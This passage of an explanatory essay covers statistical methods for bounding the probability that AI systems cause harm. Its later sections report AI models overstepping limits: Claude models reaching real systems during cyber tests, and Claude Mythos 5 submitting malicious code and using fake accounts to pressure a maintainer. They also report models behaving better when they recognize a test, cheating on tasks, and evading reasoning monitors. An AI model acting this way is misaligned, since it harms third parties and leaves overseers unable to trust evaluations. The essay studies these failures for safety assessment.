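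Theorem 5.26 bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Let H be a harmful event, and let Pₙ be the exact posterior given the n items of training data. Bengio and colleagues compare the probability of H under Pₙ if the system uses the Predictor behind its guardrail with the probability if the system withholds every prediction. The Predictor is dangerous if the log-odds of the first probability exceed those of the second by more than a chosen amount A. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If H is rare, A = 0.1 allows the Predictor to raise its probability by about 10.5% relative to withholding every prediction.

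The proof groups Predictors into bands with similar training loss, which measures how far they are from Pₙ. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training increases that share in any band. Then at every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C · R.

In each band, the share of dangerous Predictors is at most C · R, so the overall share is too. If R were 10⁻¹² and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a billion. But the theorem assumes that a finite C exists without limiting its size, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice.

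They argue that C is small because training never rewards a Predictor for what happens after its predictions are released. The data are fixed in advance, and developers are not allowed to choose between versions of the Predictor based on their effects on the world. This rules out reinforcement learning based on real-world outcomes. Without such a signal, training does not directly favor dangerous Predictors, though it could still favor them by accident.

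Bengio and colleagues argue for a small R on the grounds that the harms in question require many coordinated mistakes. In one example, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each, so the guardrail has to make 10,000 errors. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. A single flaw, such as a failure to recognize one style of manipulation, could cause all 10,000 errors, and the share might then be close to 1%. They acknowledge in an appendix that the argument weakens if harmful errors line up with directions in which the network can vary easily. The argument also doesn't cover harms that a single mistaken prediction could cause.

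Testers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but finding none would not prove the claim.

### Safety relative to the posterior

The theorem defines danger using Pₙ, not the true probabilities. Suppose a new chemical process has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, but the training data contain no evidence of this and the chance under Pₙ is one in a billion. A Predictor that matches Pₙ perfectly will let the process go ahead, and will not count as dangerous under the theorem for doing so. Bengio and colleagues state that their theorems don't establish whether Pₙ reflects the relevant hazards.

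The definition uses Pₙ because Pₙ is also the target of training. More computation should bring the Predictor closer to Pₙ even without new data, whereas getting closer to the truth may require data that nobody has. This separates dishonest or goal-directed errors from honest ignorance, but a bound on real-world risk has to cover both.

Even a system that uses Pₙ exactly might not meet the limit A, because the guardrail checks one prediction at a time and many small increases in risk can add up. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a separate argument that the whole system would be safe with a perfect Predictor. Given that argument, they also prove another asymptotic guarantee, which is simpler and doesn't need C or R. It shows that the system's risk approaches that of the ideal system as the Predictor approaches Pₙ.

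The 2024 bound is stronger in one respect, because it limits harm under the true theory if realizability holds. The 2026 theorem instead limits the chance of getting a bad Predictor. Neither has yet produced a numerical bound for a real AI system.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

All these methods start from one complete prior, which the assessor may be unable to justify. Reliability engineers have developed an alternative, conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states a few beliefs she can defend, and the method finds the least favorable conclusion over every prior consistent with them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves a general version of this problem and cites earlier special cases by Bishop and colleagues (2011), Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) and Zhao and colleagues (2019).

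*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars. The assessor wants to show that a car's probability of a fatal accident per mile is at most p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the rate for US human drivers in 2013. The developer's goal is a rate ε that is a hundred times lower. The assessor's only belief about this goal is that the car meets it with probability θ, based on evidence such as checks of the car's backup safety systems.

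If n miles pass without a fatality, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. This makes the good cars as bad as the assessor's belief allows, and the bad cars as hard as possible to detect. The posterior probability that the car meets the limit p is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

This reaches 95% after 69 million miles without a fatality if θ = 0.9, and after 476 million if θ = 0.1. The classical method, which uses no prior, needs 275 million for 95% confidence, although its 95% has a different meaning. Strong prior evidence can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, but relying on that reduction requires good grounds for the 90% prior confidence.

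No amount of driving can support a limit below ε, because the assessor's belief is consistent with every good car having a rate of exactly ε. A conventional prior would spread probability smoothly over rates below ε, which would allow stronger claims, but the assessor has no evidence for that part of the prior.

The same idea could make the valve calculation less dependent on exact weights. If an analyst can defend only the claim that the swapped-labels theory has a posterior weight of at most 0.001, the worst case gives all the remaining weight to the worn-valve theory. The average is then about 6 × 10⁻⁴, roughly ten times the original figure. She would still need to have thought of these theories. Reliability assessors have an easier task because their unknown is usually a single failure probability between 0 and 1, so they know all its possible values in advance. They still have to assume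 a model of how failures occur, typically that the trials are independent.

The worst prior also depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues warn that a prior that is worst for the probability of meeting a limit may be too optimistic for the expected failure rate, so an assessor has to solve each problem separately. Missing details in the data can cause similar errors. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies records that show when a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. It finds that even an assessor who tries to use such records conservatively can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

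## Wrong harm labels and changed deployment conditions

Mislabeled records can also make a bound from ordinary testing too low. Suppose a company tests a chatbot on three million random queries and its harm detector flags none of the answers. The company can conclude with 95% confidence that the detector would flag at most one answer in a million under these test conditions. But the company wants to know how often the chatbot will do harm next year. That rate could be higher, because the detector may miss harmful answers, real queries may differ from the test queries, and the chatbot may behave differently during a test.

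### Harmful answers that the detector misses

Let p be the true rate of harmful answers in the test, and let m be the share of them that the detector misses. The detector flags at least (1 − m)p of all answers, so

p ≤ u/(1 − m).

False alarms can only raise the flagged share, so they loosen the bound without invalidating it. If u is one in a million and m is 5%, the true rate is at most 1.05 in a million. If m is 50%, it is at most two in a million, and if m is 99.9%, one in a thousand. A small bound therefore stays small even with a mediocre detector, provided the company knows m.

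To bound m, the company needs harmful answers confirmed in some other way, such as expert review. If the detector catches 59 out of 59, the Clopper–Pearson formula gives an m of at most 5% at 95% confidence. The bounds on u and m can each be wrong 5% of the time, so the confidence that both hold is only 90%. Raising it to 95% requires the detector to catch 72 out of 72 confirmed harms, and about 3.7 million answers without a flag.

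The confirmed harms also have to be a random sample of the chatbot's harmful answers in the test. If the company took them from answers the detector had already flagged, the detector would catch all 59 no matter how many others it misses. If all 59 are in English but a tenth of the chatbot's harmful answers are in a language the detector can't read, m is at least 10% even if the detector catches all 59.

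When harms are rare, a random sample has to be very large. If one answer in a million is harmful, finding 59 harmful answers takes about 59 million answers, and people have to read them all because a search with the detector would leave out the harmful answers it misses. Reviewers could instead avoid using m by looking for harm in a random sample of all answers, but certifying a rate of one in a million this way takes three million answers, or 50,000 hours of reading at a minute each.

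Training can raise m after the company has measured it. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 harmful answers per million, and the detector catches 950 of them. If the developers train the chatbot until the flags disappear, the 50 missed answers may remain. In that case m would be 100%, even though the detector would still catch all the old confirmed harms.

A first scan for harmful incidents can miss some of them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had overlooked another set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic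 then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed such signs. The new scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The four incidents weren't a random sample, since they all happened in tests built by the same outside partner and Anthropic already knew about them. Even if they had been, catching all four would show only, at 95% confidence, that the scan misses at most 53% of such incidents.

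### Certified and corrected judges

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of human labels to correct for the errors of a language-model judge. From these labels, the tester estimates the judge's hit rate h, which is 1 − m, and its false-alarm rate f. If the true failure rate were equal to the permitted limit t, the judge would flag a share f + (h − f)t of all answers. The tester certifies the model if the share actually flagged is lower than this by a margin that allows for sampling error in h, f and the flagged share. One of the paper's simulations used a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels.

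Feng and colleagues' theorem limits the chance of certifying an unsafe model to the chosen error rate plus terms that shrink like 1/√n, but it gives no values for the constants in those terms, although they describe this as a finite-sample guarantee. They warn that their normal approximation may be imprecise for rare failures or very small sets of labels, and suggest using Clopper–Pearson bounds instead. A judge that misses 10% of harms has a 35% chance of catching ten out of ten. When that happens, the formula includes no margin for uncertainty about h, the same flaw that makes the Wald interval shrink to zero width when no run fails.

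False alarms are an even bigger obstacle for rare harms. Suppose a judge has h = 0.9 and f = 0.05, and the limit is one in a million. At the limit, harmful answers add only 0.85 in a million to the 5% flagged through false alarms. With 100 human-labeled harmless answers, the standard error of f is about 2.2 percentage points, some 26,000 times larger than that increase. Shrinking it to the size of the increase would take about 66 billion human labels. Having people check every flagged answer, about 150,000 out of three million, and counting only the confirmed harms takes far fewer labels. The company still has to bound m, which now includes the harms that the human checkers wrongly dismiss.

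*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines the same two kinds of labels into an estimate meant to be accurate on average. It restricts h and f to ranges that have a 75% posterior probability given the human labels. This adds some bias but reduces random error, and it lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. A version that treats confident and unconfident verdicts separately lowered it by up to about 30%. The estimate can fall below the true failure rate, so it can't replace u/(1 − m).

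For some guardrails, m itself can be bounded. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) study language models that read each query and block suspected attacks. They write several candidate sets of instructions for the guardrail, test each on held-out attacks, and compute a Clopper–Pearson bound on the share of attacks it misses, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of candidates. Among the candidates whose bound is low enough, they choose the one that lets through the most harmless queries. With 20 candidates, certifying a miss rate of at most 5% takes 117 attacks without a miss, compared with 59 for a single candidate.

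This bound is valid for finite samples, but it assumes that the test attacks are independent draws from the attacks the guardrail will face in use. Attackers can notice which attacks get through and repeat them, so the miss rate may rise after release.

It is also easy to certify the wrong error rate. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) let a judge of factual answers search the web when its confidence is low, and abstain if its confidence stays low. They bound the share of wrong verdicts among those it gives. If ten of 1,000 answers are harmful and a judge calls all 1,000 safe, only 1% of its verdicts are wrong, but m is 100% because it misses all ten harmful answers. Their guarantee applies to confidence thresholds fixed in advance. Choosing the best thresholds on the data used to compute the bound requires a Bonferroni correction, which they report as a more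 conservative variant.

### When real queries differ from test queries

Even with perfect labels, u applies only to the test distribution. The total variation distance between the test and deployment distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any event. If this distance is at most τ, and the chatbot responds to each query the same way in both settings, the rate of harm in deployment is at most u + τ.

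A distance of 1% therefore turns a bound of one in a million into one of about 1%, ten thousand times higher. The true rate can be that high. If 99% of real queries resemble the test queries and the other 1% are of a new kind that always leads to harm, the distance is 1% and the rate of harm is at least 1%.

A limit on the likelihood ratio preserves small bounds much better. If no query is more than M times as likely in deployment as in the test, the rate of harm in deployment is at most M · u, by the same step that capped the ratios in importance sampling. With M = 10, a bound of one in a million becomes one in 100,000. But M is infinite if even one query that is possible in deployment is missing from the test distribution.

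Getting τ or M from data is as hard as measuring rare harm. Suppose a small fraction of real queries belongs to a kind that never appears in the test. By the 3/n rule, the company would need about three million real queries to show with 95% confidence that this fraction is at most one in a million. With that many, it could measure the rate of harm on real traffic directly. Small differences in wording also matter, as Angell and colleagues found when they reworded requests.

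### Distributionally robust bounds

A distributionally robust bound is the highest probability of harm under any distribution within a stated distance of the test distribution. The bounds u + τ and M · u are the simplest examples. The table shows how the robust bound depends on the choice of distance when the test bound is one in a million.

| Assumed limit on the change | Bound in deployment |
|---|---|
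| Total variation distance at most 0.01 | about 1 in 100 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence at most 0.01 | about 1 in 640 |
| χ² divergence at most 0.01 | about 1 in 9,900 |
| No query more than twice as likely | 1 in 500,000 |

The mathematics is sound in every row, but the analyst has to supply both the distance and its limit. The last three rows also exclude any new kind of query, because their measures become infinite if anything possible in deployment has zero probability in the test.

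The assumption is easier to defend if the analyst knows what can change. Suppose a company bounds its chatbot's rate of harmful answers at one in a million for coding questions, five in a million for medical questions and two in a million for legal questions. If these bounds hold, the overall rate is at most five in a million for any mix of topics, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. The company has to test each topic separately, but it doesn't have to divide the permitted chance of a wrong bound among the three topics, because the largest bound can be too low only if the bound for the riskiest topic is too low. The overall bound can still fail if the questions within a topic change, for example because a new drug prompts new medical questions.

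A deliberate user can change the query distribution without limit. Suppose one query always produces a harmful answer and has a one-in-a-trillion probability under the test distribution. It contributes almost nothing to u, and a random sample of three million queries would almost certainly not include it. If a user who knows the query sends it every time, the probability of harm is 1 and the likelihood ratio for that query is a trillion.

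If at most a fraction b of all queries comes from such users, the overall rate is at most u + b. If b is one in 100,000, the bound is 11 in a million. But b depends on how many people want to cause harm and what they know, and it could rise suddenly if someone publishes the query.

### Models that recognize tests

All of these corrections assume that the system responds to a given input in the same way in a test as in use. Suppose instead that a model recognizes a fraction g of test runs and does no harm in those, but otherwise does harm with probability p. Its rate of harm in the test is (1 − g)p, so

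p ≤ u/(1 − g).

The news site Digital Today reports, based on material from OpenAI, that the company's GPT-5.2 recognized existing tests with a probability of 99.72%. With that value for g, u has to be multiplied by about 357. This is a worst case, because it assumes that the model never causes harm when it recognizes a test. If recognition doesn't change the model's behavior, u needs no correction. If the model recognizes every test and is harmless in all of them, the tests set no upper limit on p. More runs don't help, because they only make the estimate of the model's behavior in tests more precise.

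*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. The experiment measures what models can detect when asked, which may differ from what they notice or act on during a test.

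The evidence is mixed on whether a model's thoughts about being tested affect its behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several experiments. In one, adding or removing such thoughts changed how often models took covert actions. In another, by Knecht and colleagues, similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models.

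A newer model showed a larger effect. The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often two Anthropic models cheated on a task designed to tempt them. When the instructions included a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell from 57% to 53%. An upper bound on Fable 5.2's cheating rate measured with that sentence would be about five times too low for the same task without it. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

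The problem affects some of the best test results. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model went beyond its authorized target in 0% of cases in a new test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to the model, ran its own tests. Transformer reports that Apollo concluded low rates of misbehavior in those tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because the model recognized tests more often. OpenAI later added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

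OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17 with the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he takes similar scores as a sign that developers are losing ground. The scores alone can't show whether he is right, because a well-behaved model that recognizes tests would get the same scores.

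Testers can't solve the problem by discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test. In the experiments in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), models rarely mentioned being in a test but were probably sometimes aware of it without writing it down, so how often models mention a test is only a lower bound on how often they recognize one. The paper also cites an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the model more likely to misbehave in some cases.

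A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model, with its usual cyber safeguards off, took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most severe case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

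Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulations. The model frequently gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

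If a model misbehaves only because it thinks nothing is real, its rate of harm in tests may overstate the rate in use, so the bound would still hold. Testers can't rely on this, because the incident shows that the same belief can lead to harm outside a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Newer models behaved better in the replays, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models recognizing the test.

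### Sampling from real traffic

Testing on real conversations makes the inputs more like those in deployment and gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. In a method called Deployment Simulation, OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last response, has the new model write a replacement, and counts undesired behavior to forecast its rate after release. OpenAI can then repeat the measurement on live traffic to check the forecast. Digital Today reports that the method sharply reduced how often models recognized the test. For one behavior of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI calls "Calculator Hacking", the forecast and the actual rate differed by a factor of ten or more.

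The method can't measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, according to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below that level would take about 600,000 replayed messages without a failure.

Replayed conversations also come from people who were talking to the old model, so they don't show how users would respond to the new one or what attackers will try once they have access to it. The conversations can also retain traces of the old model. When Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of a conversation, the identity of the model that wrote the original still affected how test-like the conversation seemed.

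### Monitoring and re-certification

A company can keep measuring after release and issue a new certificate for each period, dividing the allowed error rate among the periods as in repeated testing. At a million queries a day, three days without a harmful answer support a bound of one in a million for those three days. Because the measurements come from live traffic, there is no separate test for the model to recognize, but harmful answers that the detector misses can still make the bound too low.

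Monitoring can also limit the damage when conditions change. Suppose the rate of harm suddenly rises to one in a thousand and the detector misses half of the harmful answers. At a million queries a day, the first flag comes after about three minutes on average, and the chatbot has given about two harmful answers by then. Two harmful answers may be acceptable if they are insults, but not if one is enough to cause a catastrophe.

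A certificate for the last three days covers the next three only if the company also bounds how much the queries and the model's behavior can change between the two periods. This bound is the same unknown τ as before, over a shorter time. A published attack or a model that reacts to a particular date can change the rate of harm suddenly, even though queries probably drift slowly from day to day.

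### Restricting the inputs

If a system accepts only a fixed list of inputs, the company can test each one. With 1,000 permitted requests, certifying a failure rate of at most one in a million for every request at 95% confidence takes about three million runs per request without a failure, or three billion in all. The company doesn't have to divide the 5% error rate among the requests, because it issues the certificate only if all of them pass, and any request with a higher failure rate has at most a 5% chance of passing. The result holds for any mix of requests, including one chosen by an attacker, as long as the model behaves the same way in the test as in use.

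The list of inputs has to cover everything that affects the system's behavior, including any earlier requests it remembers and web pages it reads. A chatbot that accepts free text can only filter that text, and a certified miss rate for the filter is valid only if future attacks resemble the tested ones.

Limits on what a system can do don't depend on predicting its inputs. AISI concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A perfect barrier would make the detector, the queries and the model's beliefs irrelevant, but barriers can fail. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. If a barrier fails with probability c, and the probability of harm with the barrier working is at most u, the total probability of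 harm is at most u + c. To certify a total below c, the company also needs a bound on the probability that the system causes harm when the barrier fails.

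## From a bound on one event to a number for catastrophe

Suppose a company, after correcting for missed harms and changed conditions, has a sound upper bound of one in a billion on the chance that a chatbot answer gives real help with a biological weapon. At a million queries a day, the chatbot gives at most 0.365 such answers a year on average. Whether one of them leads to mass deaths depends on who asked, what that person already knew and whether anyone stops them. If the chance that each such answer leads to a catastrophe is at most r, the yearly probability of a catastrophe by this route is at most 0.365r. Tests of the chatbot can't measure r, and without a limit on r the yearly bound is 0.365.

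### Defining the catastrophe and listing the pathways

The company also has to decide what counts as a catastrophe. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A small upper bound on the probability of harm at OpenAI's threshold doesn't imply a small bound at California's.

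Some events are defined too loosely to have a probability. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) puts the risk that a misaligned model, acting on its own, contributes substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether an action contributed substantially, so calculating a probability requires a rule that settles such cases in advance.

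A catastrophe can also happen in several ways. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers eight pathways, such as a model sabotaging safety research, planting hidden flaws in code or copying itself to outside computers. If pᵢ bounds the probability of a catastrophe by pathway i, and q bounds the probability of one by any route not on the list, then

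P(catastrophe) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p₈ + q.

If each of the eight pathways had a proven bound of one in a million but the company could defend only a bound of one in a thousand for q, the total would be about one in a thousand, and more work on the eight pathways would hardly change it. Anthropic's report covers this remainder with a separate claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", which it supports with reasoning about possible pathways rather than a number.

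### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems so that these pieces are explicit from the start. A guaranteed safe system comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states mathematically what the system must not cause
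- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee may be a proof, a sound upper bound on the probability of violating the specification, or an asymptotic guarantee, which is much weaker in practice.

The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, exaggerate the danger. A model of a chemical plant, for example, could treat every leak as an explosion. The bound would then stay valid even if nobody knew which leaks explode.

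Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model for the risks that matter most. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world, and that biology and society are too complex to model in enough detail for a useful proof. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the world model doesn't have to be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification and on how people use the system. This is a good answer for a plant controller that can move only six valves, but it is less convincing for a chatbot that talks to millions of people. A model that exaggerates the danger would have to allow for users acting on almost anything the chatbot writes, so the resulting bound would probably be vacuous.

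AI could help write the world model or learn it from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they act and keep a simplified version for formal analysis. The paper cites earlier methods that measure how much the simplified version differs from the original.

The bound has to include any remaining error. Suppose that after every possible history, the model's probabilities for the next step are within total variation distance ε of the true ones. Over T steps, the probability of harm can then differ from the model's value by up to T · ε. For a system that acts once an hour for a year, keeping this error below one in a million requires ε to be below about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. It isn't practical to establish such a small ε from data alone, so the modeler would need well-tested physical laws or large safety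 margins.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme at ARIA, a British government research funding agency. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs first.

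The programme has since changed course. Ammann gives two reasons in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*. AI progressed faster than expected, so ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning part and moved its £18 million to software tools for modeling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's web page for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, the core mission of building a mathematical assurance toolkit is unchanged. The programme ends in late 2027.

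The new plan still includes upper bounds on the probability of harm. One suggested specification limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. Supermartingales, which also appeared in the proof of the Bayesian bounds, are one type of certificate that could support such a limit.

Such a certificate gives every state of the system a score that is never negative, is at least 1 in any harmful state, and on average doesn't rise from one step to the next. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever reaching harm is then at most the starting score. For example, the machine that at each step breaks or retires, each with probability one in a million, can have a score of 1 when broken, 0 when retired and one half while running. The average score stays at one half, so the machine eventually breaks with probability at most one half. Checking this bound takes one line of arithmetic,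 whereas interval iteration took 5.8 million steps to reach it.

Finding a good score is much harder for a power grid controlled by a neural network. Ammann suggests training another network to propose one and checking it with a small, trusted program. A bad proposal then wastes time but can't produce a false proof. The certificate still covers only the modeled grid, and Ammann notes that as proofs become easier to produce, people have to place more of their trust in the specifications and assumptions. The plan therefore includes tools for auditing these, and monitors that compare the model with what actually happens. When the two disagree, a monitor can hand control to a simpler backup system, provided the disagreement is detectable before harm occurs.

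### Adding and multiplying failure probabilities

A certificate for a large system usually combines smaller certificates for its parts. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how this might work for agents built on language models. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each part has a guarantee that holds if its inputs meet a condition, and one part's guarantee ensures that the next part's condition is met.

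Bensalem and colleagues give the example of a care-home robot told to visit three residents and bring water if needed. One layer checks the plan against the caregiver's request and the rules before the robot moves. A second checks that the robot is certified for the conditions in the building. A third controls the robot's speed, force and distance from people as it acts. They argue that fewer than three layers can't do all this, because the necessary information arrives at three different times.

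They assume for illustration that the three layers fail with probabilities of 5%, 10% and 8%, and that the system is safe only if all three work. The table converts their safety figures into failure probabilities.

| Calculation | Probability that at least one layer fails |
|---|---|
| Sum of the three probabilities | at most 23% |
| Independent layers | 21.3% |
| Sum minus the three pairwise overlaps of 2% each | 17% |
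| Exact value, with a triple overlap of 0.4% | 17.4% |
| Chain rule, with assumed conditional probabilities | 14.3% |

The sum is valid however the layers affect each other, but it is loose because it counts a run twice if two layers fail in it. Subtracting all three pairwise overlaps removes too much, because a run in which all three layers fail is then not counted at all. The 17% that Bensalem and colleagues present as a safe bound is below their own exact value of 17.4%, because the inequality behind it gives a lower bound on the risk.

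A tester can still use the overlaps safely by adding the share of runs where the first layer failed, the share where the second failed but the first worked, and the share where the third failed but the second worked. This gives 5% + 8% + 6% = 19%, which counts every failed run at least once.

The chain rule multiplies the probability that the first layer works by the probability that the second works given that the first did, and so on. It is exact and does not require the layers to be independent. But the paper's conditional probabilities imply that the first two layers fail together 4.3% of the time, while the calculation that gives 17.4% assumes they do so 2% of the time, so the 14.3% and 17.4% apply to robots with different joint failure rates.

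If an accident happens only when all three layers fail, shared failures can make the calculated risk too low rather than too high. Multiplying 5%, 10% and 8% gives 0.04%, but the assumed probability that all three fail together is 0.4%. Without information about how the failures depend on each other, the best upper bound is 5%, the smallest of the three probabilities. Bensalem and colleagues expect shared failures when one language model runs several layers, and conclude that these only make the bounds too cautious. That is true of the sum of the failure probabilities when any single failure is enough to cause an accident, but not of their product.

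Multiplying bounds for several layers is sound if each one bounds the probability that a layer fails given that the earlier layers have failed. Suppose the first layer fails at most 5% of the time, the second fails in at most 30% of those cases, and the third fails in at most half of the cases where the first two have failed. All three then fail together at most 0.75% of the time. To support the 30% figure, the tester needs plans that the first layer wrongly approved. At a failure rate of 5%, collecting 100 such plans takes about 2,000 plans and a reliable way to recognize the mistakes.

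### Sampling an agent's steps

Bensalem and colleagues give three reasons why standard sampling theory doesn't supply the numbers for their formulas. Each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it, so the steps aren't independent trials. The uncertainty grows with each added layer, and how it grows depends on how the estimation errors are related. The layers also share a language model, which links their failures.

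The tester can avoid the first problem by counting whole runs. If every run starts from a fresh session with a randomly drawn task, the runs are independent even though the steps within each run are not. A Clopper–Pearson bound on the share of runs in which a layer fails is then sound, even if the same instruction can produce different plans, because that variation is ordinary randomness. A crude solution to the second problem is to divide the permitted error rate among the layers and add the resulting upper bounds. The sum is a valid bound even if the layers fail together.

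Whole runs take a lot of resources to test, though, and the results don't justify claims about longer runs or a changed building. Bensalem and colleagues list methods that tolerate dependence between steps, including the betting approach behind e-values, but none of these methods yet handles changing behavior, different kinds of layers and shared failures all at once. They describe their formulas as a target for certification, not as certificates ready for use.

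### If the argument itself is wrong

All these calculations give the probability of harm on the condition that the argument behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain what happens when it might not be. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

Suppose a calculation gives a risk of one in a billion, but the argument behind it has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in a thousand if the argument is flawed. The case where the argument is sound contributes about 10⁻⁹ to the total risk and the case where it is flawed contributes 10⁻⁵, so the total is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the calculated figure. Improving the calculated figure to one in a trillion would leave the total almost unchanged. The table shows how the total depends on the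 chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 (nothing known) | 1 in 100 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 1 in 91 million |
| 1% | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The flaw may lie in the theory, the model or the calculation, and there are examples of all three. In the 19th century, before anyone knew about radioactivity, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's loss of heat that it was at most a few hundred million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of about six megatons, but it reached 15 because they had treated one form of lithium in the bomb as inert. In 1999, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one team's software used imperial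 units where another's required metric ones. Machine-checked proofs can remove most errors of calculation, but they would not have corrected Kelvin's theory or the bomb's model.

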